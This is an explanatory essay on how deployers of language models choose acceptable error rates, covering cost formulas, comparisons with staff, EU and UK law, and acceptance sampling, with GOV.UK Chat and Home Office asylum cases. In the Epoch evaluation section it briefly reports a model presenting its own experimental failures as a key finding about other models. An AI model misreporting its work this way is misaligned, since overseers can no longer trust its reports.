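# How organisations that deploy AI models set acceptable error rates for behaviour they cannot measure

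## What a deployer has to decide, and why the error rate is hidden

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI model, usually one it did not train. A bank, a hospital or a public office becomes a deployer when it pays for access to a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, and builds a service around it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction. As Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), providers develop a system and place it on the market, while deployers use it under their own authority and must monitor its performance if the Act classes it as high-risk. The provider may have tested its model thoroughly, but rarely on the deployer's own customers, documents and rules. The deployer therefore has to decide how often the model may be wrong and still stay in service.

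A benefits office, for example, might use an assistant to answer claimants' questions about what they can claim, when to report a change of income, and how to appeal. The true error rate, r, is the share of all outputs in real use that are wrong. The tolerated error rate, t, is the highest r at which the office is willing to run the system, in this case 2%. If the assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, the office will accept up to 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 wrong answers a month, or 4,000 if use doubles. The office knows t because it chose it, but it does not know r.

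A score cut-off is a different number from t, though the two often look similar. Many systems attach an automatic score to each answer, say between 0 and 1, and the office might release every answer that scores above 0.9 and send the rest to a caseworker. The cut-off determines whether a single answer is released, while t applies to the whole stream. A cut-off of 0.98 does not guarantee a 2% error rate, because answers with that score could be wrong one time in ten. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses one symbol for the limit on the error rate among the answers that the AI releases, and separate thresholds to determine whether a single answer passes. The method uses experts' verdicts on a set of pilot answers to find a release rule that respects the limit with high probability. Moving a threshold can change which answer gets released, so verdicts collected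 at one setting do not generally carry over to another.

The number of errors a limit allows also depends on which answers it covers. If the benefits office released 80,000 answers and held back 20,000 for staff, a 2% limit on released answers would allow 1,600 wrong ones, while a 2% limit on all 100,000 would allow 2,000.

### Four choices inside one number

Setting a limit of "at most 2% wrong" involves four decisions. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) name each one in *Results-Actionability Gap*, a study of how product teams evaluate LLM systems.

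A *construct* is the goal or quality worth assessing. For the benefits office, it might be whether claimants get correct information about their entitlements. A *measurement* makes the construct observable through an instrument, such as a caseworker who checks each answer against the regulations, a claimant's rating or a scoring program. A *metric* is a measurement that produces a number, such as the share of answers an expert marks wrong. An expert's written opinion is a measurement but not a metric. A *criterion* is the value that counts as good enough, which here is 2%.

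The way errors are measured can greatly change the error rate. *One note in three* (2026) is a census of errors in three AI scribes, tools that write up consultations for doctors. When only the review standard changed, the share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28% to 97%. The paper also cites a vendor's published rate of 90.2% for captured information, which counted an omission as a defect only if it was major or critical. The benefits office's 2% therefore has no fixed meaning until the office states who checks the answers, against what, and how strictly.

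The choice of metric can mislead even when every verdict is right. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss an app that claimed 99.8% accuracy at detecting melanoma, a skin cancer so rare in the general population that a program answering "no melanoma" every time could score about as well. The benefits office's overall error rate can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose 5,000 of its 100,000 monthly answers concern disability benefits and 1,000 of those are wrong, while the other 95,000 contain another 1,000 errors. The overall error rate is then 2%, although people asking about disability benefits get a wrong answer 20% of the time.

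Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the work slightly differently, into selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them on representative data and setting the threshold for acceptance. Balancing deserves to be a separate step. An organisation that worries about false statements, unequal treatment and unsafe advice can set a limit for each or combine all three into one score. A single score is easier to report, but it lets a good result on one measure offset a bad result on another, and the weights that determine how much are easy to overlook.

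Teams can also make the first three choices and never make the fourth. A practitioner who worked on case-management software told van der Maden and colleagues about a meeting at which designers, product managers and engineers discovered that they had been discussing different things. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer has support in the customer's documents, because it was the option people rejected least. That choice had already shifted the construct, since an answer can be grounded in an outdated leaflet and still be wrong. The practitioner then asked what the team would do with a groundedness score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product over bad scores. Nobody answered, so the team had a metric but no criterion for acting on it.

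### Why the correct verdict is missing

Ground truth is the correct verdict on an output. If the office had ground truth for all 100,000 answers, it could calculate the share that were wrong and compare it with 2%. Developers of older machine-learning systems often had something close to this, such as a collection of skin images, each labelled with a diagnosis. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that teams building on general-purpose LLMs have no such collection and must create test data "out of nothing".

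The verdict can be missing for several distinct reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

**Checking takes a lot of time.** If a caseworker needs six minutes to check an answer, checking 100,000 answers a month takes 10,000 hours, the working time of more than sixty people. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization* (Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues), written from inside a large professional-services firm, lists among the open problems that human verification does not scale to a deployment across an enterprise. Even a modest test set can be slow to build. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, describes teams that spent months collecting and labelling data because their fields had no public examples.

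**A deployer may learn of errors late.** One team in that study ran an insurance system and learned of the system's mistakes only through consequences such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. The benefits office is in a similar position when an appeal overturns a decision months after the assistant's answer.

**Experts disagree.** A team interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising, although the developers had not. More work would not have settled which judgement to record as correct.

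**The relevant attribute is unrecorded.** An office that does not record claimants' ethnicity cannot directly compare error rates between ethnic groups. Privacy rules may also prevent deployers from reading users' conversations with the model, as they did for product developers at Microsoft interviewed for *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024).

**The fault is too rare to show up reliably in a sample.** If two out of about 100,000 answers a month are dangerous, a random sample of 500 has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them.

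**Real use differs from the test.** In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six document tasks typical of regulated finance. One model got 92.7% of all elements right across the six tasks but only 31.9% on reconciling account balances. A deployer whose work involves a lot of reconciliation would learn little from the overall figure. Ahuja also warns that the artificial documents used for four of the tasks were cleaner than real ones, with no scanning faults or inconsistent drafting, so accuracy in use would probably be lower.

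Three faults at the benefits office show that these obstacles affect some faults more than others. In the first, the assistant's summary of a claimant's file tells a caseworker that the claimant has no dependants, when the file lists two. This is a hallucination, a statement that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. In the second, two claimants in identical circumstances ask the same question, and the one with a foreign-sounding name gets a more discouraging reply. In the third, a claimant who has run out of money asks how to get through the month, and the assistant suggests spacing out insulin doses.

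| Obstacle | False summary | Biased reply | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is costly | Someone must reread the whole file | Someone must compare many replies, since one alone shows little | The check may need a clinician, not a caseworker |
| Truth arrives late | The error may surface only at an appeal | A gap in successful claims may take a year to appear | Harm follows the conversation, often out of the office's sight |
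| Experts disagree | Whether an omission matters | Whether a brisk tone is discouraging | Whether a warning makes the advice acceptable |
| Attribute unrecorded | Seldom a problem, as the file is available | Often decisive | The claimant's illness may not be on file |
| Fault too rare | Unlikely if errors run near 2% | Small gaps between groups need large samples | Often the main obstacle |
| Users differ from the test | Real files contain poor scans and contradictions | Testers may all write in standard English | People in distress may mention a danger only in passing |

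The office can check a summary for false statements by comparing it with the file, and can check as many summaries as its budget allows. A biased reply is harder to detect, because the fault lies in the difference between two answers, each of which might look acceptable alone. Unsafe advice may be obvious to anyone who reads it, but the office would have to find it first. One sampling exercise with one group of reviewers is therefore unlikely to work for all three kinds of error.

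Even with an answer key, the error rate is hard to measure because the key can be wrong. In one test case in Ahuja's study, a client's figures fell below every legal threshold for a category, but the key placed the client in that category. Two models were marked down for answering correctly, while a third appeared to make no errors because it made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

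### What deployers do in practice

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners for 45 to 60 minutes each between February and May 2025. The practitioners worked in fields that included healthcare, law and municipal services, at organisations ranging from fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Most used models through a provider's interface and did not train their own, so the study reflects the deployer's situation unusually closely.

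Twelve of the 19 described starting with "vibe checks", informal trials judged by feel. Seventeen collected feedback from users, fifteen worked with experts in the field, and thirteen had tried automated tests. Only three actively used an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's outputs as acceptable or faulty. Some teams consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running a full benchmark suite on its product. One designer of a creative-writing assistant scored each version out of ten in a large spreadsheet, but said the result still came down to vibes.

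Van der Maden and colleagues defend these informal methods as a necessary adaptation to systems whose outputs vary and whose correct answers are open to dispute. Their defence is persuasive for a team finding out what to look for, but the methods are less useful to an office that needs to know whether r is below 2%. Fifty carefully read answers would contain about one error on average if the true rate were 2%, and two or three if it were 5%, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

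Seventeen of the 19 also had trouble turning results into improvements, because they could not tell from a poor score whether the fault lay in the instructions, the document search or the model. The counts do not give reliable rates for deployers in general, because they are based on self-reports from people recruited largely through professional networks and conferences. The sample may also leave out teams that have given up on formal evaluation.

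The earlier Microsoft study combined 26 interviews with a survey, which Nahar and colleagues emailed to 12,878 staff. They received 332 responses, of which 182 were to the part about LLMs. They give the figure 36.3% beside a statement that many teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently, so it appears to be the share reporting that problem. Van der Maden and colleagues instead summarise the survey as showing that only 36.3% of teams have proper mechanisms. Nahar and colleagues also wrote that 76.6% of respondents mentioned manual effort, but the later summary says that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing. If 36.3% is the share reporting the problem, the survey still describes a lot of manual checking, but it does not show that nearly two thirds of teams had no proper evaluation.

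A wider and more recent study by Pan and colleagues, conducted between April and November 2025, included 20 case studies and 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, one person accounts for about three percentage points. The case studies are more informative. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set (a curated list of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of one version against another. Every case-study team that used an LLM judge also used human review. In the arrangement Pan and colleagues describe, experts received the answers the judge scored with low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest.

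Three of the 19 practitioners in the interviews used LLM judges, compared with about half of Microsoft's respondents and 52% of the 31 in the agent survey. Differences between the populations probably explain much of the gap. Microsoft had built internal tools for the purpose, and Pan and colleagues recruited partly at events for people who build agents. Human judgement was dominant in all three studies.

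### How little is known about the numbers

None of the three studies' findings include the error rates at which organisations release or withdraw a system. This is a large gap, because every one of these teams must have decided at some point to go ahead. At Microsoft, an internal Deployment Safety Board must approve any LLM feature before release. Nahar and colleagues describe that process but give no acceptable rate of wrong answers. One of their interviewees asked, of testing in general, "What's the bar". Another had a figure of 99%, but only for reliability testing, which the interviewee considered measurable and a clear goal.

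Legal rules do not specify an acceptable error rate. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but does not say what level is appropriate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, official guideline or court decision that defines it, and they expect the coming technical standards to deal mostly with procedure. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites guidance telling lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable. The paper adds that what is acceptable should depend on the task, because an invented citation matters less in an exploratory memo than in a document filed with a court.

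Ahuja's paper is a rare example of a fully specified pass mark. Under its "production bar", at least 99% of elements must be correct across every case and every repeat, identical input must produce identical output, at least 95% of citations must occur in the source, and stated confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. A weaker "demonstration bar" requires one fully correct run on one case, which is roughly what a management committee sees when a supplier presents a tool. Of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 passed the demonstration bar and 32 passed the production bar. The exact counts depend on where Ahuja set the marks, which Ahuja describes as one operator's view and "practitioner-elicited, not derived".

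That candour is useful because readers can dispute a written number. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes making it routine through a documentation card for high-stakes uses, where a team records its release thresholds, labelled as choices, and explains why it decided to release. The benefits office could easily enter its 2%, but it would also have to explain why it chose that figure over 1% or 5%.

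## What makes an error rate acceptable

A deployer can defend an error rate by weighing the consequences of errors, by comparing the system with the staff whose work it takes over, or by citing a limit set by an authority. Some teams do none of these and keep a threshold that came with their software. A rate such as the benefits office's 2% may be acceptable on one of these grounds but not on another.

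### Weighing benefits against costs

Suppose each answer from the assistant saves the office £2 of staff time, whether or not it is right, and each wrong answer costs £100. If b is the benefit per answer and C is the cost of an error, releasing an average answer gains b and loses r × C. Release therefore pays as long as

r ≤ b / C

If each answer saves £2 (b) and each error costs £100 (C), the limit is 2%. Over a month, 100,000 answers save £200,000 and 2,000 errors cost £200,000, so the office breaks even at 2% and gains only below it. At 1% it would gain £100,000 a month. If a wrong answer saves no staff time, because the claimant phones anyway, the limit becomes b / (b + C), which here is 1.96%.

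Errors rarely all cost the same. Suppose 19 in 20 wrong answers cost £100 each, but the other costs £4,000 because the claimant misses a deadline and loses months of payments. The average cost of an error is then 0.95 × £100 + 0.05 × £4,000 = £295, and the limit falls to £2 / £295, or about 0.7%. An office that kept its limit at 2% could save £200,000 a month but lose £590,000 through errors.

The office is unlikely to know what share of its errors are serious, but the acceptable error rate depends heavily on that share. The limit is 1.1% if one error in 50 costs £4,000, and 0.4% if one in ten does.

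The formula also leaves open whose costs count. The office keeps the £2, but much of the harm falls on claimants. An illustrative split of the same costs might look like this:

| Who pays | Ordinary error | Serious error (1 in 20) | Average per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office | £20 for a second phone call | £400 for handling an appeal | £39 |
| The claimant | £80 in lost time and late payment | £3,500 in missed payments and debt | £251 |
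| Others | Nothing | £100 for the tribunal and advice charities | £5 |
| Total | £100 | £4,000 | £295 |

If the office counted only its own cost of £39, its limit would be 5.1%, more than seven times the figure that includes everyone's costs. The benefit to claimants should also be counted. If a quick answer is worth £1 to the person who asked, b rises to £3 and the limit rises to about 1%.

Even a complete account of harms and benefits weighs one person's loss against another's gain. An office might reasonably refuse to make that trade for the insulin advice in the earlier example, however much staff time the assistant saved. It would then need a separate limit for dangerous answers, because a figure for average harm would hide them.

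The rule so far also assumes that the staff the assistant would replace make no mistakes. If they give wrong answers at a rate h, and their errors cost the same as the assistant's, replacing them avoids h × C as well as saving b. Release then pays if r ≤ h + b / C. If staff are wrong 1% of the time and an average error costs £295, the limit is about 1.7%. On cost alone, the office could therefore justify an assistant that makes more mistakes than its staff. Many people would find that hard to accept, and people often argue for the stricter condition that r should be no higher than h.

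### Comparing the system with staff

"It makes no more mistakes than our staff, so it is acceptable" sounds like common sense, but it depends on several premises:

1. The assistant and the staff handle the same cases.
2. Reviewers mark both by the same standard.
3. Their errors are equally serious.
4. Someone is equally likely to catch the errors before they do harm.
5. Someone answers for the assistant's errors as they would for a caseworker's.

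Comparing an assistant's error rate with that of caseworkers is fair only if both answer the same mix of questions. An assistant often takes the easy questions and passes harder ones to staff. Suppose caseworkers get 0.5% of simple questions and 5% of complex ones wrong, while the assistant gets 1% and 10% wrong. If 40% of the caseworkers' questions are complex, their overall error rate is 2.3%. If only 5% of the assistant's questions are complex, its overall rate is 1.45%. The assistant looks better although it is twice as likely to be wrong on either kind of question. An organisation could avoid this by giving both the same random selection of questions.

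A fair comparison marks the assistant and staff to the same standard. Reviewers usually check a new system more closely than they check staff, which can make it look worse. It can also look better if reviewers trust fluent writing. The census of AI medical scribes showed how much an error rate can change when only the review standard changes. Mixing the answers together and hiding who wrote them would help, unless reviewers can recognise the assistant's style.

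Comparing an assistant's error rate with that of staff assumes that their errors are equally severe. If staff are wrong 2% of the time and each error costs £100, their mistakes cost £2 per answer on average. An assistant that is wrong 1% of the time at £295 an error does more damage, at an average of £2.95 per answer.

Comparing an assistant's error rate with a caseworker's assumes that their errors are equally likely to be caught. A hesitant caseworker may ask a colleague, and a claimant on the phone can query something that sounds odd, but a confident written answer gives fewer signs that it might be wrong. An assistant can also repeat the same misreading of a new rule to everyone who asks, whereas a caseworker's misreading affects only that caseworker's claimants.

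Accepting an error rate presumes that someone is answerable for the errors. A manager can ask a caseworker for reasons, retrain them or move them to other work. None of this works in the same way for a model that the office rents from a supplier. The office can name a person with the power to correct or withdraw the model, but that person needs information about its errors to act on.

The argument also assumes that the staff's own error rate, h, is acceptable. An office with a large backlog and poorly trained staff could have an unacceptably high error rate, and matching it would do little to justify using a model. Many offices would have to measure h before they could use the argument.

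Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tried something close to this comparison on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the models on a rubric, a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that the task was fine to automate. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the two leading models averaged 65%.

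Epoch published another round in November. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A deployer who used the index to choose between them would have missed how much they differed on this particular work.

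The first two premises hold up fairly well here, because the tasks were real and the grading followed the standard for employees. Severity is harder to judge from a rubric score. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% may reflect success on the easier requirements. They treat it as a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those outputs if a person had submitted it.

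In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. In the November round, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to rely on them to catch such mistakes themselves.

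Epoch compared the models with what it expects of its employees, who may also fall short of that on a first attempt. The results therefore do not establish that the models err more often than employees do. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so a deployer that would otherwise hire a contractor for that task might decide differently from one that applies Epoch's standard for employees.

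Epoch accepts some errors. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart in one try "most of the time", and it now partly automates that step. Dropping the task also left a set that leans towards work the models cannot yet do. "Most of the time" would be a poor standard for benefits advice, but a bad chart is usually easy to spot and redo, so C is small and the cost rule allows a high error rate.

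### Letting a public authority set the limit

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority, rather than the organisations that build and use a system, set the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs over which it must hold, ε. Engineers would then test the system, which would pass if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than δ. Fixing δ first prevents a developer from measuring the system and then choosing a limit it already meets.

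Levy and Perl take aviation as their model. A safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per hour of operation. They stress that this figure came from decades of expert deliberation and public commitment, and that engineering alone could not have produced it. They also compare δ to a speed limit. Society accepts the accidents that still happen at the legal speed because people want to get around, and publishing δ would make a similar trade-off explicit.

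The aviation number would make little sense for most office work. At 100,000 answers a month, a limit of one wrong answer in a billion would allow the benefits office about one mistake every 830 years. The analogy is still useful because aviation sets the limit for each function according to how bad a failure would be.

Levy and Perl apply a similar idea to an emergency braking system for cars. They divide the total allowance among conditions such as glare and a scratched lens, weighting each by how often the car meets it. The benefits office could do the same with topics. If disability questions make up 5% of answers, limits of 1% on those and 2.05% on the rest would allow an overall error rate of about 2%. These limits would have ruled out the earlier case, where an acceptable average hid a 20% error rate on disability benefits.

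The testing method is harder to transfer. The tester takes one input, makes many slightly altered copies and records how strongly the model favours the best wrong answer for each. If those scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the probability that a random alteration would cause a failure. The tester repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The tester needs the model's confidence scores but not access to its inner workings.

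For camera images, "slightly altered" has a fairly clear meaning, and poor light doesn't change whether an image shows a pedestrian. Open-ended language has no agreed range of inputs. "My partner has moved in" and "my partner has moved out" differ by one word but call for different advice, while two claimants can describe the same problem in almost entirely different words. For δ to mean anything, the authority would have to decide which questions, languages, spelling mistakes and lengths of conversation it covered, and claimants would still ask about things outside that list.

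Levy and Perl acknowledge much of this problem. They report that for random typing errors in text, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then fails. The estimates can still be good, and in one check they came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures. One remedy they suggest is to certify a narrower range of changes, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning, which would be easier but would cover less of what people type.

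The benefits office could not learn its r even from a valid certificate, because the method starts from inputs that the model already gets right and estimates how often small changes spoil the result. If an assistant gave the same outdated benefit rate however the claimant phrased the question, the method would not count that as an error. The required samples can also be impractically large. Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, but for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence the formula gives more than two billion billion inputs. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and did not certify a real one.

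These objections apply mainly to the testing. The proposal that someone other than the deployer should choose the limit is more persuasive, because the deployer often keeps the savings while others bear the harm. Levy and Perl want the people affected to be able to challenge the limit and its justification. But they do not specify how the authority should choose the limit, and it would face the same uncertainty about costs as the benefits office. Their certificate also leaves out fairness, which needs its own limits. According to them, no major jurisdiction has yet set a numerical error limit for high-risk AI.

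### What the law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring an acceptable error rate for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires risk management to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", and requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Neither article gives a number. The Act places the Article 9 duty on providers, although Levy and Perl describe it as a duty on deployers.

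Deployers have different duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. To meet these duties, a deployer needs some way to check whether the system is as accurate in its own work as the provider declared.

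An office can also become a provider without training a model, for example by changing the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits. A chatbot that explains general rules would probably fall outside that list. A tool that summarises a claimant's file for the official deciding the claim is harder to classify, because the Act exempts some preparatory tasks but not systems that profile people.

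The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefit eligibility. The date for a given office therefore depends on the amended text. A UK office, like the one in the example, is subject to UK law for its own claimants, whatever the EU date.

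The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The framework explicitly does not prescribe a level, and organisations are supposed to determine and document their own. The benefits office would therefore have to write down its 2%, but the definition fits the office poorly because claimants bear most of the risk.

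Liability can shift some of the burden of errors back to the organisation that deploys the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a single wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot said that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

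Air Canada suggested that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this and found no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not consider what error rate would be acceptable. The airline provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case does not settle whether evidence of careful testing and a low error rate would have been a defence. But it suggests that an organisation may gain little from showing that 98% of its answers are right when a customer has received a wrong answer.

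Compensating claimants would also lower the error rate the benefits office could accept. If the office had to cover every claimant's loss, its own average cost per error would rise from £39 to £290, and its limit would fall from 5.1% to about 0.7%. If only one claimant in ten obtained compensation, the limit would still be about 3.1%. Liability therefore corrects the office's incentives only to the extent that claimants discover errors and pursue compensation.

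### Two public bodies decide whether to release

The UK's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the site's published guidance. The service invited 1,000 people to try an early version in late 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful. Experts who assessed a sample were less satisfied, and the team concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK.

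Some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. This weakens the argument that users will catch mistakes, so a public body may need a lower error rate than a less trusted organisation offering the same answers. The usefulness ratings could not establish whether the error rate was acceptable, since a person who believes a wrong answer may well find it useful.

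The team did not release the chatbot to the public at that point. It made changes and, as *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains, began another pilot with people who use the site to run a business. Over the two later pilots, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. By March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy had reached 90%, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. The team then decided to open the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK app, making it available without publicity on 26 March and launching it officially on 14 May.

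The 10% of answers that miss the standard in a 90% accuracy score are probably not all wrong in the benefits office's sense. If they were, the error rate would be five times the office's limit. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, and the Government Digital Service says that inaccurate answers often dealt with some parts of a question but not others. A partial answer may send someone to the right page, or it may leave out the condition that disqualifies them. The published score does not separate these cases, so it cannot be used in the cost rule.

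The service answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the answers it gave, about 79% of in-scope questions received a fully accurate answer. Leaving some questions unanswered is reasonable if a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one. The team took this view when it chose to give a partial answer or none rather than misleading information.

In its account of the release, the Government Digital Service said the chatbot's scores were in line with industry benchmarks and higher than those of widely used consumer assistants on government questions. This comparison is fair for people who would otherwise ask one of those assistants, but less relevant to those who would have read the guidance or phoned an official.

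*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability, and a rule that each new version should improve at least one without compromising the others. This rule shows whether the system is improving, but not when it is good enough, and the post gives no pass mark. After the quiet release, the Government Digital Service reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions and that performance matched the recent pilot. At 90% accuracy, around a thousand answers could have fallen below the standard in the first few weeks.

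The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gave its asylum tool to staff instead of the public. The tool uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for the officials who decide asylum claims. The ministry's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before use and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had missing information.

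Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Decisions sampled from the two groups were similar in quality. About six of the 26 users who answered a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

The comparison of decisions is closer to a fair test against staff than most deployers manage, because the same quality-assurance tool assessed both groups. But the officials in the trial never saw the 9% of summaries that the specialists had removed, so the trial tested the tool together with a full expert check and cannot show how good the decisions would be without one. The Home Office also acknowledged that the trials were small and relied on self-reporting, and that it needed a larger sample to assess value for money.

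The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it continuously afterwards. On 20 April 2026, the minister Alex Norris answered a parliamentary question about error rates (*Asylum*, 2026) by repeating the 9% figure. He did not say what rate the department would tolerate. The tool became operational a week later. Norris then told Parliament that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that the department was setting out its approach to ongoing evaluation.

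The requirement to read everything is the department's main safeguard, but it is hard to reconcile with the time saved. Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript. That may be too strong, since a good summary could help someone read the full record faster. But an official who reads faster because of the summary may also be less likely to notice what it left out.

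The cost rule suggests that such a saving can justify only a low error rate. If an official's time costs £30 an hour, 23 minutes is worth £11.50. An error that did £10,000 of harm would outweigh the saving if it happened more than once in about 870 cases, and wrongly refusing an asylum claim could do far more harm. Not every faulty summary leads to a wrong decision, so the rate of wrong decisions caused by faulty summaries is lower than 9%, but the trial was too small to estimate it.

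After the rollout, specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45, or 22%, failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 failed again. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, estimates that 0.3% of summaries were checked. The number of summaries is not public, so that figure is based on an estimate of about 70,000 cases in the period.

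Open Rights Group also says that error rates are higher than in the pilot, but the two percentages measure different things, so they cannot show whether the tool has become better or worse. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. After the rollout, a summary failed if specialists judged it not useful for getting oriented in a case or scored it 2 or below for consistency. Illingworth found that the form also scores whether the summary omits the most important facts, but that a low score on this does not count as a failure.

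The Home Office has kept the tool in use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the department regularly monitors performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. Neither the published evaluation nor Norris's answers set a limit against which an inspector could judge the failure rates of 9% and 22%.

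## Acceptance sampling: deciding from a limited sample

The Home Office checked a sample of its asylum summaries, but it published no rule for how many failures would stop the tool. In acceptance sampling, an organisation sets such a rule in advance by deciding how many items to check and how many faults to allow. It accepts the whole batch if the sample has no more faults than allowed, and rejects it otherwise.

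Factories adopted the method because they could not afford to check everything they made or bought. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out a way to protect a buyer against faulty batches at the lowest cost of inspection. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, reported that their later sampling tables had reduced costs across the Bell System, the American telephone network. The Second World War spread the idea. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* gives the example of bullets. An army that tests none may discover the duds in battle, but test-firing every bullet would leave none to use.

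The benefits office can check an answer without destroying it, but each check takes six minutes. It cannot check every answer, so it has the same reason to sample as the telephone company.

### The parts of a sampling plan

In the simplest plan, an inspector draws n items at random from a batch and counts the faults. The inspector accepts the batch if the count is no higher than c, called the acceptance number, and rejects it otherwise.

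To choose n and c, the office needs two error rates. JMP's *Acceptance Single Sampling Plan* (2025), a help page for statistical software, defines the acceptable quality level (AQL) as the poorest acceptable quality. A good plan nearly always accepts a system at the AQL or better, and nearly always rejects one at the rejectable quality level (RQL) or worse.

By chance, a sample can lead the inspector to reject a good system or accept a bad one. The producer's risk, α, is the probability of rejecting a system at the AQL, and the consumer's risk, β, is the probability of accepting one at the RQL. ASQ, a professional society for quality specialists, traces both ideas to Dodge and colleagues at Bell Laboratories. At the benefits office, a wrong rejection would mainly hurt the office, which would lose the savings from a good assistant, while a wrong acceptance would mainly hurt claimants, who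 have no say in how large β should be.

The office's tolerated error rate of 2% should be the plan's rejectable level. A plan with an AQL of 2% is designed to pass assistants that are wrong 2% of the time, and it would also pass some that are much worse.

If each sampled answer has the same probability r of being wrong, the binomial distribution gives the probability of acceptance:

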